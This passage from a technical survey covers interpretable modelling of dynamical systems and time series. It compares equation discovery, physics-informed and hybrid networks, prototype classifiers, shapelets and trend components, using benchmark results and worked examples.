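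A researcher can also train a flexible network and then run symbolic regression on its output to get a formula. *An Empirical Investigation of Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression for Dynamical Systems* (2026) tried this with a neural ODE, a network that outputs the rate of change of the state. Symbolic regression found all three equations of the test system when run directly on clean data, but only one when the data had 5% noise. It found two from the neural ODE's output, even when the network had trained on the noisy data, so the network seems to have filtered out some of the noise. It did not correctly recover a term in the third equation that averaged 0.045, next to a constant of 2.079. A formula obtained this way also inherits the network's errors. For example, a transformer trained on orbits yielded a false force law, as discussed later.

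### The wrong variable

*Discovery of Nonlinear Multiscale Systems* (2018) gives two conditions for SINDy to work: the user must have measured the states that drive the dynamics, and the library must be rich enough to express the law. The conditions are connected, since the choice of variable determines which terms the law needs. The population equation x′ = x(1 − x) has two terms, x and −x², and a polynomial library contains both. Now suppose the sensor records y = ln x, as many instruments with a logarithmic scale do. By the chain rule,

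y′ = x′/x = 1 − x = 1 − e^y.

This is just as short, but no finite polynomial equals e^y. SINDy would return an approximation such as

y′ = −y − y²/2 − y³/6.

This equation is accurate to about 0.01 while the population is between half its limit and the full limit. At 1% of the limit, it gives y′ = 10.3 instead of 0.99. The user would have an equation that contains three plausible terms and fits her data but fails badly in a new situation, where equations are supposed to be most useful.

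Adding e^y to the library solves this case, but only if the user suspects it is needed. Very large libraries also cause problems. When Brunton and colleagues added fourth- and fifth-order terms to the library for a simple linear system, SINDy no longer reliably identified the system, because combinations of the extra terms could approximate the true ones.

### Learning coordinates and equation together

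Champion, Lusch and colleagues (2019), in *Data-driven discovery of coordinates and governing equations*, have a network search for variables in which the law is short. They use an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder φ that compresses the measurements x into a few coordinates z = φ(x) and a decoder ψ that reconstructs x from z. A SINDy model g(z) = Θ(z)Ξ describes how the coordinates change, where Θ is the library and Ξ holds the weights. Training minimises

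‖x − ψ(z)‖² + λ₁‖x′ − ∇ψ(z) g(z)‖² + λ₂‖∇φ(x) x′ − g(z)‖² + λ₃‖Ξ‖₁.

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The next two penalize errors in the equation's predictions of how fast the measurements and the coordinates change, and the last keeps the weights small. Training also periodically sets weights below a threshold to zero, as in SINDy.

Champion and colleagues tested the autoencoder on 128 measurements made by mixing the three Lorenz variables and their cubes. It found a seven-term model that did not look like the Lorenz equations, but after a suitable change of variables the model had the same terms, with similar coefficients up to an arbitrary scaling. On simulated video of a pendulum, the autoencoder found the correct equation in five of ten training runs. Champion and colleagues say the method needs nearly noise-free data. *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System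 Identification* (2026) sets out to address this limitation.

Asking for a short equation does not always settle which coordinates to use, a problem that Koopman models share. In the population example, take w = 1/x, the habitat available per animal. Then

w′ = −x′/x² = 1 − w.

This law is exact and has two terms with weights of 1 and −1, as does the law for x, so both incur the same penalty on the weights. The autoencoder could return either law, or any rescaled version. All of these predict the population equally well, but a biologist who expects crowding to appear as −x² would not find that term in the equation for w. In the Lorenz test, Champion and colleagues knew which form they were looking for when they changed the variables, but someone studying an unknown system would not.

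### How often the true equation comes back

Benchmarks with known equations show that a method can fit the data well without recovering the right equation. *LLM-ACES* (Abhyankar, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested many methods on ODEBench, a set of 63 systems with up to four variables. It counted an equation as recovered if its form was correct, whatever its coefficients. The table gives the results, with median squared errors scaled to the size of the signal.

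| Method | Error from the original starting point | Error from a new starting point | Equations recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SINDy | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.51 | 20.1% |
| PySR | 3 × 10⁻³ | 0.88 | 18.7% |
| Operon | 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.26 | 4.0% |
| ODEFormer | 5 × 10⁻³ | 0.38 | 17.1% |
| Language model alone | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.45 | 0.0% |
| LLM-ODE | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻³ | 9.5% |
| PySR with chosen experiments | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 9 × 10⁻¹³ | 62.3% |
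| LLM-ACES | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 70.8% |

Among the methods limited to fixed data, the language model on its own fitted the original trajectory best but recovered no equations. The last two methods could request new trajectories, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of the others.

Several equations can fit the same trajectory, and new data can help distinguish them. A pendulum obeys x″ = −sin x, but for swings below 0.1 radians, sin x and x differ by less than 0.0002, so the spring law x″ = −x fits equally well. A single swing from 2 radians distinguishes the two, since sin 2 is 0.91. LLM-ACES automates the choice of new data. A language model proposes which operations to allow, such as sines or exponentials, and PySR fits an equation within each proposal. The program then looks for a starting point from which the fitted equations predict very different trajectories,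 requests data from there, and repeats the cycle ten times.

The language model accounts for only part of LLM-ACES's performance. PySR already reached 62.3% with experiments chosen without a language model. In a smaller test on 30 systems, LLM-ACES recovered 26 with the language model and 23 without it. Choosing the starting points at random also reduced the number to 23. With one run per system, a difference of three could partly be luck. However, the experiments used GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

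A language model may also recall an equation instead of finding it in the data, because many test systems are textbook examples. When Abhyankar and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to propose equations directly, it recovered 17 of the 63 systems exactly. It recovered two after they replaced the system and variable names with neutral labels. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) made recall harder with 239 tasks, some of them known physical models in an unfamiliar form and others synthetic. The best method reached 31%. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports single-digit percentages for all the methods it compared on LLM-SRBench's 128 synthetic problems.

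In tests on the same 63 systems, Ziaei Bideh and colleagues found that genetic programming predicted derivatives more accurately than other methods at low noise, but produced long and inaccurate expressions at high noise. SINDy's equations stayed short, which may mean it dropped real terms along with the noise. They also tested 14 systems that vary in space as well as time. On clean data, PySR and two versions of SINDy recovered six of them with every coefficient within 5% of the truth, and no method recovered any of the other eight. For one of those eight, a fluid flowing through a channel, genetic programming's equations had a low error but did not describe the real dynamics.

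### Good curves from the wrong reactions

In biology, it matters in practice whether an equation captures the mechanism or only fits the curve. For example, a drug may block one particular reaction, so a researcher needs to know whether that reaction takes place. In *SysBio-SR*, Rao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 198 published models of processes such as cell signalling and metabolism, and listed the reactions in each. They gave 11 methods one simulated trajectory per system, then tested the resulting equations from a different starting point. For three methods that output reactions, they also compared the proposed reactions with the true ones on 161 systems. They scored this comparison with F1, which combines the share of proposed reactions that are real with the share of real reactions found, and equals 1 when the two lists match.

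Their own method, KineSelect, did best, with an average F1 of 0.447. From the new starting point, it predicted 65 of the 161 systems with an R² of at least 0.90, but its F1 was below 0.5 on 18 of those. On one system, KineSelect and an earlier method, SISR, both had an R² of 1.00, but their F1 scores were 0.92 and 0.43, respectively.

A model that fits the data more closely can represent the mechanism less accurately. For each system, Rao and colleagues chose the simplest KineSelect candidate model whose fitting error was within a set factor of the lowest. Raising that factor from 1.05 to 20 increased the average F1 from 0.323 to 0.417, but predictions from the new starting point became worse, with R² falling from 0.598 to 0.527. The more accurate models often contained extra terms that matched the curve but did not correspond to any reaction.

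Recovery also depended on the type of reaction. KineSelect's F1 was 0.503 for reactions whose rate is proportional to the concentrations involved, but only 0.059 for Michaelis–Menten reactions, whose rate kx/(K + x) levels off as the concentration x rises. If K is 10 and x never exceeds 0.5 in the data, this rate differs from the straight line kx/K by at most 5%, so the trajectory shows almost no levelling off. KineSelect's small set of candidate K values also caused part of the failure. For 72% of the true values, the nearest candidate was off by more than a factor of two. Rao and colleagues suggest fitting trajectories from several starting points together.

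Brunton and colleagues had met the same problem in simulated flow past a cylinder, where vortices form in a regular cycle. The model's variables x and y describe the cycle, and z describes the change in the average flow. Once the flow has settled, z is nearly equal to x² + y², so the quadratic term xz and the cubic term x(x² + y²) have nearly the same values. SINDy returned the incorrect cubic form when given only settled data, but returned the correct quadratic form when the data included the flow's approach to its cycle. A long record of normal operation may therefore be less informative than a short record of a disturbance.

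### Real pendulums and falling balls

All these benchmarks use simulated data. The best-known success with real measurements dates from 2009, when Schmidt and Lipson applied genetic programming to motion-tracking data from oscillators and pendulums. Their search returned known laws of physics, including an energy law for a chaotic double pendulum. Brunton and colleagues call this work a seminal breakthrough, but add that such searches require a lot of computation and scale badly to large systems. The search also started from positions, angles and their rates of change, the variables a physicist would have chosen.

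*Discovery of Physics from Data* (2019) reports less success with a simpler system. It applied SINDy to measured and simulated falls of balls that differed in size and mass. Measurement noise and changing air drag obscured the law of gravitation and led to an erroneous model. On simulated falls with drag, SINDy returned a shifted value for gravity or a quadratic term with no physical basis. The value for gravity could shift because, if air resistance averages 0.5 m/s² during a fall, a constant acceleration of 9.3 m/s² will fit the data fairly well. The models became more reliable when SINDy had to find the same form of law for every ball, but they still differed from the measurements.

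A more modest approach is to keep the known law and use SINDy to model only what that law doesn't explain. This comes close to building in physics in advance. *Learning Discrepancy Models From Experimental Data* (2019) did this with a real double pendulum, using SINDy to model the energy lost to friction. Even in this experiment, the table under the pendulum swayed and stored a little energy, which the equations of an ideal pendulum leave out.

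### When the inputs already have meaning

A recovered equation can match a system's mechanism more directly than a score map or a hidden state can. De Felice and colleagues accept this only where the input variables already correspond to the concepts an expert reasons with. They doubt that the variables do so in physiological or financial series, where experts rely on more abstract quantities than the ones recorded.

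People who use these methods can reply that scientists often do measure the right variables. Chemists measure concentrations and engineers measure angles and pressures because theory has already shown that these matter. For other cases, Champion and colleagues propose learned coordinates, and they agree that there is no reason to expect sensors to record the right variables. Learned coordinates are only a partial answer, as the laws for x and 1/x show. But a short equation still gives an expert much more to work with than an unnamed hidden state, because she can ask which quantity would grow and fade in the way the equation describes.

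For the engineer's machine, the outcome depends on whether she has recorded thermal stress. If she has, she could give SINDy, which also works with step-by-step rules, her stress values, the temperatures, and a library that contains max(0, xₜ − 90). The four hours in the earlier table would then determine both coefficients of her rule, 0.9 and 1. If she has recorded only temperatures, there would be no more reason to expect a joint method to find stress than to expect it of a network trained to forecast temperature.

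## Building in known physics

Engineers who already know all or most of the law behind a series can build it into the model instead of searching for equations. The law's parameters, such as a friction coefficient, the speed of a wave, or the rate at which the body clears a drug, have a meaning outside the model. Fitting the model to data also estimates these quantities, and a user can check the estimates against a handbook or a laboratory test. Like a correctly discovered equation, a correct law also holds outside the range of the training data. But these benefits depend on whether the model follows the law and whether the data can determine the law's parameters.

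### A penalty for breaking the law

A physics-informed neural network, or PINN, takes a time t as input and outputs the state u(t) at that time. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis introduced the standard version in 2019. Take the spring from the previous section, with unknown friction c and stiffness k, so that x″ + cx′ + kx = 0. Training minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ (u(tᵢ) − xᵢ)² + λ (1/m) Σⱼ (u″(sⱼ) + c u′(sⱼ) + k u(sⱼ))².

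The first sum measures how poorly the network fits the readings xᵢ. The second penalises violations of the equation at chosen times sⱼ, called collocation points, which need no measurements. Training estimates the friction c and the stiffness k along with the network's weights.

A penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out. Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, warn that even a large training dataset does not guarantee that the network will obey the equation, and that a system that conserves energy only approximately may behave qualitatively differently from one that conserves it exactly. Suppose the true spring has no friction and obeys x″ = −x, but the network's output follows x″ = −x + 0.01x′. Over 50 swings, the average squared violation is below 0.0004, yet the amplitude grows almost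 fivefold. Readings from only the first few swings would differ little from the network's output.

### Training failures and their repair

PINNs can also fail on equations with simple solutions. Krishnapriyan and colleagues tested PINNs on the convection equation, ∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0, which describes a wave moving at speed β without changing shape. At speeds above 10, the error was almost 100%. They concluded that the penalty makes the loss very hard to minimise. They reduced the error by a factor of up to 10 to 100 by either starting with a slow wave and gradually raising its speed, or training on one stretch of time after another.

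Researchers disagree about what causes these failures. *FP64 is All You Need* (2025) attributed them to ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is too imprecise for the optimiser to keep making progress, and recommended 64-bit arithmetic. Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, argue that the optimiser often succeeds, but only at the collocation points, where training checks the equation. Because a wave of height zero also satisfies the convection equation, a network can match the starting wave, drop to zero between collocation points, and still satisfy the equation at almost all of them. In their failed runs, the violations were small at the collocation points and large between them. On a wave equation, 64-bit training had succeeded with 10,201 points inside the domain but failed with 144.

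Their remedy adds a penalty on how steeply the violation changes around each point. The table compares this remedy with 64-bit arithmetic alone and gives errors relative to the size of the solution.

| Equation | 64-bit alone, about 10,400 points | 64-bit with the added penalty | Points used with the added penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convection | 0.0072 | 0.000005 | 800 |
| Reaction | 0.050 | 0.00003 | 456 |
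| Wave | 0.0081 | 0.0004 | 444 |
| Allen–Cahn | 0.055 | 0.0004 | 4,396 |

The older explanation better fits the results for the Allen–Cahn equation, whose solution has sharp boundaries. In 32-bit training, errors stayed high both at the collocation points and elsewhere, and switching to 64-bit arithmetic fixed most of the problem.

Anurag, Adhikari and colleagues (2026) argue in *LIGO-PINN* that the network's initial weights also matter, and that adding collocation points where the violations are large still fails on complex equations. *Expressive Shallow Networks for Physics-Informed Learning* (November 2026) describes 64-bit arithmetic and better optimisers as "not enough" in its subtitle.

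Andersen and Matsubara also test only equations whose coefficients are all known, so their results do not show whether a PINN would find the right c and k from measurements, which is the use that matters most for interpretation. But their diagnosis suggests that anyone who fits a PINN to data could check it by evaluating the equation at new times, which requires no new readings.

### A guarantee from the architecture

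Instead of penalising violations, a designer can choose an architecture that cannot violate the law. A Hamiltonian network takes a position q and a momentum p and outputs a single number H(q, p), which plays the part of the energy. The model then moves the state according to

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

By the chain rule,

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) − (∂H/∂p)(∂H/∂q) = 0.

H stays constant whatever the weights are, even before training, apart from small errors when a computer solves the equations in steps.

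A Hamiltonian network is guaranteed only to conserve energy. An ordinary spring (H = p²/2 + q²/2) and one that stiffens as it stretches (H = p²/2 + q⁴/4) both do so, and only data can distinguish them. The guarantee also makes predictions worse when the real system loses energy. In *Augmenting Physical Models with Deep Networks for Complex Dynamics Forecasting*, Yin, Le Guen and colleagues (2020) trained a Hamiltonian network on a simulated pendulum with friction. The logarithm of its squared error was −0.35, against −2.84 for a network with no built-in physics. Adding an unrestricted network to the Hamiltonian one to account for the friction lowered the figure to −3.97.

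Milder constraints are less risky. Loman and Baker (2025), in *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations*, give their networks a non-negative output function because a chemical reaction cannot run at a negative rate. De Felice and colleagues prefer building constraints into the architecture to adding penalties, because they think penalties provide only limited guarantees. They concede that architectural constraints can severely limit what a model can express, and suggest building larger models from simple layers that keep their properties when combined.

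### Completing a known equation

Often the known law is correct but incomplete. A hybrid model keeps the known terms and adds a neural network N for the rest, for example

x′ = −kx + N(x).

A numerical solver computes the path from this equation, and training adjusts k and the network's weights until the path matches the data. The known term is an exact part of the model. Solving the equation can also give better parameter estimates than penalising violations. Yin and colleagues fitted the complete pendulum equation, without any added network, with an average parameter error of 0.45%. The error was 7.1% with the Deep Galerkin method, which penalises violations much as a PINN does.

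The main difficulty is that N can compensate for any error in k. Suppose x is the amount of a drug in the blood. The body clears it at a rate of 0.5 per hour, and it enters at a constant rate of 1, which the modeller does not know. The patient starts with an amount of 4, which falls towards 2. All the models in this table fit perfectly:

| k | N(x) | x′ at x = 4 | x′ at x = 2 | Half-life once the inflow stops |
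|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (true) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.4 hours |
| 0.8 | 1 + 0.3x | −1 | 0 | 0.9 hours |
| 0.2 | 1 − 0.3x | −1 | 0 | 3.5 hours |

Replacing k with k* and N(x) with N(x) + (k* − k)x leaves the equation unchanged for any k*. More readings, more precise readings and new starting doses would not help identify k, since the models make the same predictions for all of them. But a doctor who used the wrong k to decide how long to wait after stopping the drip could make a serious mistake.

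Loman and Baker demonstrated this with a simulated substance that stimulates its own production and decays at a constant rate. When they supplied the formula for production, the data determined the decay rate well, even though the formula's parameters were unknown. When they replaced the formula with a network, a wide range of decay rates fitted the data equally well, and repeated training produced many different production curves.

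The same thing happens when the terms are multiplied. Ecologists often write the respiration of an ecosystem as R = R_b · Q₁₀^((T − T₀)/10), where T is the temperature, T₀ a reference temperature, R_b the base rate and Q₁₀ the factor by which respiration rises with 10 degrees of warming. Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024), in *Causal hybrid modeling with double machine learning*, point out that if a network computes R_b from inputs that include temperature, it can account for any part of the temperature effect. The fitted Q₁₀ then depends partly on chance.

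General knowledge about N can narrow the choice. In the drug example, the inflow cannot be negative, which rules out any k below 0.25 on these data. If the inflow also never falls as x rises, k must be at least 0.5. Loman and Baker show that a function that levels off at high x would determine the rate exactly, but only if the data reach values of x high enough for the levelling off to matter.

### Keeping the network small

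Yin and colleagues choose the model in which the network does as little as possible:

minimise ‖N‖ subject to the model reproducing the data,

where ‖N‖ measures the size of the network's output over the training data. They prove that under mild conditions exactly one split between the known part and the network achieves this minimum. In a simulated chemical system where the known equation covered diffusion but not the reactions, fitting that equation alone gave an average parameter error of 67.6%. Adding a network without any restriction reduced the error to 6.4%, and keeping the network small reduced it to 2.3%. For the pendulum with unknown friction, the error in the period fell from 13.2% to 4.0%.

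The proof also shows how a unique answer can still be wrong. The method attributes as much of the motion as possible to the known term, including any part of the missing term that resembles it. If the drug readings are spread evenly between 2 and 4, the network's output is smallest when k = 0.18, not at the true value of 0.5. Lowering k to 0.18 adds 0.32x to x′, which replaces part of the constant inflow, so the network supplies only 1 − 0.32x. The pendulum is an easier case because gravity depends on the angle and friction on the speed. These are nearly uncorrelated over a full swing, so neither term can substitute for the other.

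This probably explains a result in Takeishi (2026), *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*. In one of his simulated systems, the known force was proportional to the position v and the missing force to v³, which is strongly correlated with v. Keeping the network small left an error of 0.187 in the parameter, compared with 0.013 for his own method. His method looks for a flat minimum, a solution that still fits well after small changes to the network's weights. It assumes that a wrong parameter requires a finely tuned network to compensate. The table shows his results on three other tasks.

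| Task | Error in | No remedy | Small network | Flat minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated pendulum, angles | parameter | 0.0199 | 0.0004 | 0.0037 |
| | forecast | 0.091 | 0.431 | 0.082 |
| Simulated pendulum, video | parameter | 0.122 | 0.117 | 0.050 |
| | forecast | 9.07 | 8.98 | 9.59 |
| Real wind tunnel | parameter | 0.696 | 0.044 | 0.019 |
| | forecast | 53.1 | 52.8 | 50.9 |

On the wind tunnel data, the models' forecast errors are almost the same but their parameter errors differ by a factor of more than 30, so no one could have picked the right model from its forecasts. On the pendulum angles, the method with the most accurate parameter estimate had by far the worst forecasts. The reference value for the wind tunnel comes from the dataset's creators, not a separate measurement. Takeishi also acknowledges that his method is not guaranteed to find the correct value without assumptions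 about how the data arose.

### Separating the effects, and a test on real respiration

Cohrs and colleagues make the estimate of Q₁₀ orthogonal to the unknown part, meaning that small errors in the unknown part hardly affect it. Taking logarithms turns the respiration formula into a sum:

log R = log R_b(X) + log Q₁₀ · (T − T₀)/10,

where X stands for the other weather variables and the season. One model predicts log R from X, and another predicts the temperature term from X. Subtracting the predictions from the actual values leaves the variation that X cannot explain, and the slope of one remainder against the other is log Q₁₀. For example, if nights 5 degrees warmer than expected have 22% more respiration than expected, Q₁₀ is about 1.22², or 1.5. The first two models must learn from different data than the final slope, so that their overfitting does not affect it.

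The method was applied to data from a measuring tower in Neustift, Austria, which records the exchange of carbon dioxide between land and air every half hour. Photosynthesis stops at night, so the exchange then equals respiration. In simulations with a true Q₁₀ of 1.5, the method recovered this value more reliably than training a network and Q₁₀ together, especially with little data. On the measured respiration, its estimates were consistent with published values. This is encouraging, but comparing them with a separate measurement at the same site, such as respiration in a sealed chamber, would be a stronger check.

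The method works only if X includes every important common cause of temperature and respiration and R_b does not depend directly on temperature. In the drug example, it cannot estimate k because N depends on x itself, so no unexplained variation in x remains once x is known.

### Changing the experiment

In the drug example, stopping the inflow for an hour would settle the question, because N would then be zero and x would fall at the rate k. Measuring another variable can also help. Loman and Baker simulated two substances that stimulate each other and decay at the same rate. Noisy readings of only one left the decay rate uncertain and gave wrong predictions for the other, but readings of both gave estimates of the rate and the unknown function that were close to the true ones.

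Ye, Toloubidokhti and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Hybrid Deep Generative Models*, train a model on recordings from several versions of a system and tell it which recordings belong together. Their theory requires at least seven settings for a driven pendulum whose friction and driving force the network must represent. In simulations, recovery of these quantities became good at seven settings and levelled off from eight. Even then, the theory identifies the network's variables only up to a linear mixture, as with Koopman coordinates.

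The best earlier hybrid reproduced the observed swings slightly better than Ye and colleagues' model, with an error of 0.027 against 0.029. But from new starting positions, its error was 1.74, compared with 0.069 for theirs. Their model also reduced the error in the known physical parameter from 0.041 to 0.016. They suggest using predictions from new starting points as a check when the true parameters are unknown. This check can expose a poor model, but every model in the drug table would pass it.

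### Which parts are evidence

| Model | What the designer imposes | What the data determine |
|---|---|---|
| PINN | The form of the equation, approximately | The path and any unknown coefficients |
| Hamiltonian network | Conservation of some energy, exactly | The energy function |
| Hybrid | The known terms, exactly | Their coefficients and the missing terms, if the data can separate them |

Under De Felice and colleagues' definition, a built-in rule that the expert accepts is aligned from the start. Such a rule makes the model easier to read, but it is not evidence about the system. The Hamiltonian network, for example, conserved energy even when trained on data from a pendulum with friction. The learned parts can be evidence because the data could have contradicted the expert. For Yin and colleagues' pendulum, the network's contribution measured 132 when the built-in equation lacked friction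 and 8.5 when the equation was complete.

Suppose the engineer builds her stress rule into a hybrid that predicts wear, but estimates from the data how fast stress fades. An estimate of 0.9 per hour would support her rule if training runs with different remedies gave the same rate, as did a separate test on a resting machine. If temperature swings caused the cracks instead, the network would have to supply nearly all of the predicted wear, a sign that her rule explained very little.

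## Prototypes, shapelets and trend components

A cardiologist is more likely to recognise an abnormal heartbeat by its resemblance to one she has seen before than from an equation, and a nurse may describe a fever as rising and then levelling off. *Towards Transparent Time Series Forecasting* (Kacprzyk, Liu and van der Schaar, 2024) cites research showing that people read line graphs as trends and focus on the highest and lowest points and on reversals. A doctor who gives a drug usually wants to know how high its concentration will peak and when, which is hard to see if each forecast hour is explained separately.

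Some models predict by comparing a series with earlier cases, or by building a forecast from simple shapes. The user sees the comparison or the shapes that produced the prediction, so these models are at least partly interpretable by design.

### How a prototype network classifies a series

Małkus, Bobek and Nalepa (2025), in *ProtoTSNet*, adapt a design from image recognition called ProtoPNet. An encoder turns the series into a sequence of hidden vectors Z. The network also stores a set of prototypes, each of which is a short stretch of hidden vectors belonging to one class. It slides each prototype P along Z and keeps the best match:

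sim(P, Z) = max over all stretches of log( (d² + 1) / (d² + ε) ),

where d is the distance between P and a stretch of Z, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A final layer multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up to give each class a score. At the start of training, a prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class.

Suppose a heart monitor has one prototype for a normal rhythm and one for an early beat, with ε = 0.0001. A new recording has a squared distance of 0.1 from the early-beat prototype and 1 from the normal one, so the similarities are 2.40 and 0.69. With the starting weights, "early beat" scores 2.40 − 0.35 = 2.05 and "normal" scores 0.69 − 1.20 = −0.51.

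Training pulls each series towards a prototype of its own class and pushes it away from prototypes of other classes. At this stage a prototype is only a list of numbers. A step called projection then replaces it with the hidden vectors of the closest stretch in the training data, so the user can look at the recording that stretch came from. Training readjusts the final layer after each projection.

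On 30 datasets, ProtoTSNet had an average rank of 3.90 among eight methods. ROCKET, which offers no explanations, had the best average rank, 2.73. ProtoTSNet ranked above the two other methods with built-in explanations.

Małkus and colleagues also planted known patterns in the first 40 of 100 time steps and filled the rest with random values. The network classified every test series correctly, and every prototype overlapped the planted pattern. But one also covered a long random stretch, because matching part of the pattern was enough to identify the class. A user seeing that prototype might think the random stretch mattered.

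The most similar prototype can also be misleading. In a dataset of 15 hand movements, it belonged to the correct class about 90% of the time for the median class, but only 8% of the time for one class. A user who looked only at the most similar prototype for that class would almost always see a different movement. The network's decision depends on all the weighted similarities, including negative ones. Pushing it to rely only on positive similarities made its decisions easier to follow but lowered its accuracy from 88.3% to 85.2%.

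### Close for reasons a person would reject

The distance d is measured between hidden vectors, and training doesn't link those vectors to properties a person would use. A prototype explanation is faithful to the last step, since the network computes its prediction from the similarities, but it doesn't show why two recordings are similar. *Prototype-Guided Classification Sub-Task Decoupling Framework* (2026), which presents another prototype classifier, acknowledges that its feature extraction "remains implicit".

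Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested the problem in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, using networks that identify birds in photographs. After they changed the pixels too slightly for people to notice, the network matched a prototype of a bird's head to another bird's stomach but still identified the species correctly. In a second experiment, they compressed the images of half the species before training. When they gave the network an uncompressed photograph of one of those species, its similarity to the prototypes dropped sharply, although the compressed and uncompressed versions looked the same to people. The network had learned to use traces of the compression, and its explanations did not reveal this.

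Something similar could happen with heart recordings. If most patients with a certain disease came from one hospital whose machines leave a faint hum in the recordings, a network could match new patients to them by the hum. A cardiologist, seeing two recordings from patients with the same disease, might well think the network had matched them by heartbeat.

In *ProtoSSL*, Song, Sethi and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they could see the resemblance in heart recordings. Their system first learns 1,000 prototypes from unlabelled recordings. It then assigns each diagnosis the 14 that respond most differently to patients with and without that diagnosis, and projects them onto labelled recordings. Seven final-year medical students judged these prototypes and those of a prototype network trained directly on the diagnoses, using 20 recordings that both systems had classified correctly.

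| | Trained directly on diagnoses | ProtoSSL, not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (area under the ROC curve) | 0.900 | 0.881 |
| Prototype is a good example of the diagnosis | 66.4% | 91.4% |
| Prototype and recording are a convincing match | 67.9% | 82.9% |

The more accurate network had less convincing prototypes. For about a third of its correct predictions, the students did not accept the match used to explain the prediction. Song and colleagues suggest that training on labels favours patterns that separate the classes over patterns typical of them. However, the difference may come partly from extra data, because ProtoSSL had also learned from a much larger collection of recordings, and the students did not judge a network trained on that collection with labels. The study also left out wrong predictions, so it cannot show whether a prototype would help a doctor notice a mistake.

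Few studies test whether prototype explanations are faithful. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) examined in detail 101 papers on prototypes in medical imaging. Only 26 offered explanations based on cases or parts of cases, and only four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful. People do seem to like the format. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), participants interviewed about bird identification tended to prefer prototypes to lists of concepts, though some found particular prototypes ambiguous.

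### Naming the property that makes two series similar

Changing one property of an input at a time can show why a network treats two inputs as similar. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) does this for photographs by altering hue, contrast, saturation, shape or texture and measuring how important each is to a prototype. For a heart recording, a researcher could filter out the hum, stretch the beat or reduce its height, and see which change lowers the similarity most. *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations* (2025) argues that a similar example should come with an explanation of its relevance, and adds importance scores to heart-recording prototypes. Like other importance scores, these show only where the relevant part is.

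Another option is to choose the distance in advance. *Deep Learning For Time Series Analysis With Application On Human Motion* (2025) defines the prototype of a group as the series x that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ d(x, xᵢ),

where the user decides what d is. The choice matters a great deal. Take two heartbeats, (0, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), which have the same peak one step apart. If d is the squared difference at each time step, the prototype is their average, (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0), a low, wide bump that neither patient had. A distance that first lines up the peaks would keep the sharp shape but ignore the delay, which is a problem if the delay is the symptom.

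A single distance can also hide an obvious difference. The machine's four temperatures from earlier, 80, 95, 100, 85, rise and then fall, while the sequence 100, 85, 80, 95 falls and then rises. Yet the cosine similarity of the raw readings is 0.985, because all the temperatures are large positive numbers. The cosine similarity of the hour-to-hour changes is −1, the lowest possible value. *Predict Backbone, Graft Dynamics* (2026), which uses similar past episodes to forecast, calls such misleading matches "pseudo-similar". It scores overall shape, local changes and the mix of frequencies separately, so a user can at least see in which respects two episodes agree.

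### Shapelets

A shapelet is a short subsequence whose presence indicates a class. Ye and Keogh introduced the idea in 2009. In its basic form, the distance from a shapelet s to a series x is the distance to the best-matching window,

D(s, x) = min over positions i of ‖s − (xᵢ, …, xᵢ₊ₗ₋₁)‖,

where l is the length of s. The search tries many subsequences of the training series and keeps those whose distances best separate the classes. It works on the readings themselves, so the user can lay the shapelet over the series and check the match.

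For the patient whose intervals between beats were 800, 800, 500 and 1000 milliseconds, a useful shapelet is (500, 1000), an early beat followed by a pause. Its distance is 0 from this series, 361 from a steady rhythm of 800, and 200 from a series with the early beat but no pause, so a threshold of 100 identifies this patient.

The user can also see why the shapelet fails. A patient with a slower heart might have intervals of 1000, 1000, 625 and 1250, which is the same event with the same proportions. Its distance from the shapelet is 280, so the rule misses it. Dividing every interval by the patient's usual interval fixes this, and a cardiologist could suggest that without knowing anything about neural networks.

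This clarity can disappear when a classifier combines many shapelets. Małkus and colleagues tested a shapelet method in which a forest of decision trees makes the final classification. They also searched each variable separately, so a shapelet could not represent a joint change in, for example, heart rate and blood pressure. They found that shapelets or post-hoc methods did better than ProtoTSNet on a few datasets, including one of handwriting, possibly because the classes differed in fine local details.

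### Forecasts made of simple curves

Component models build a forecast by adding curves that people can recognise. The best-known neural version is N-BEATS, which Oreshkin and colleagues introduced in 2019. In its interpretable form, each block of the network fits part of the history with a simple type of curve, subtracts it, and passes the remainder to the next block. The forecast h steps ahead is the sum of a trend and a seasonal part:

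ŷ(h) = (a₀ + a₁h + a₂h² + …) + Σₖ (bₖ cos(2πkh/H) + cₖ sin(2πkh/H)),

where H is the length of the forecast. The network computes the coefficients from the history, and the user can plot the two parts separately.

Whether a pattern is labelled seasonal or trend depends partly on the forecast horizon H. Suppose a machine warms by 10 degrees between 6 a.m. and noon every day and then cools again. A 24-hour forecast can put this warming in the seasonal part. A six-hour forecast that starts at 6 a.m. has no seasonal curve long enough to represent it, so the same warming appears mostly as a trend. An engineer who takes "trend" literally might conclude that the machine is getting steadily hotter. Even if the trend were real, she could not infer its cause from the forecast, since a worn bearing and a warm week can produce the same line.

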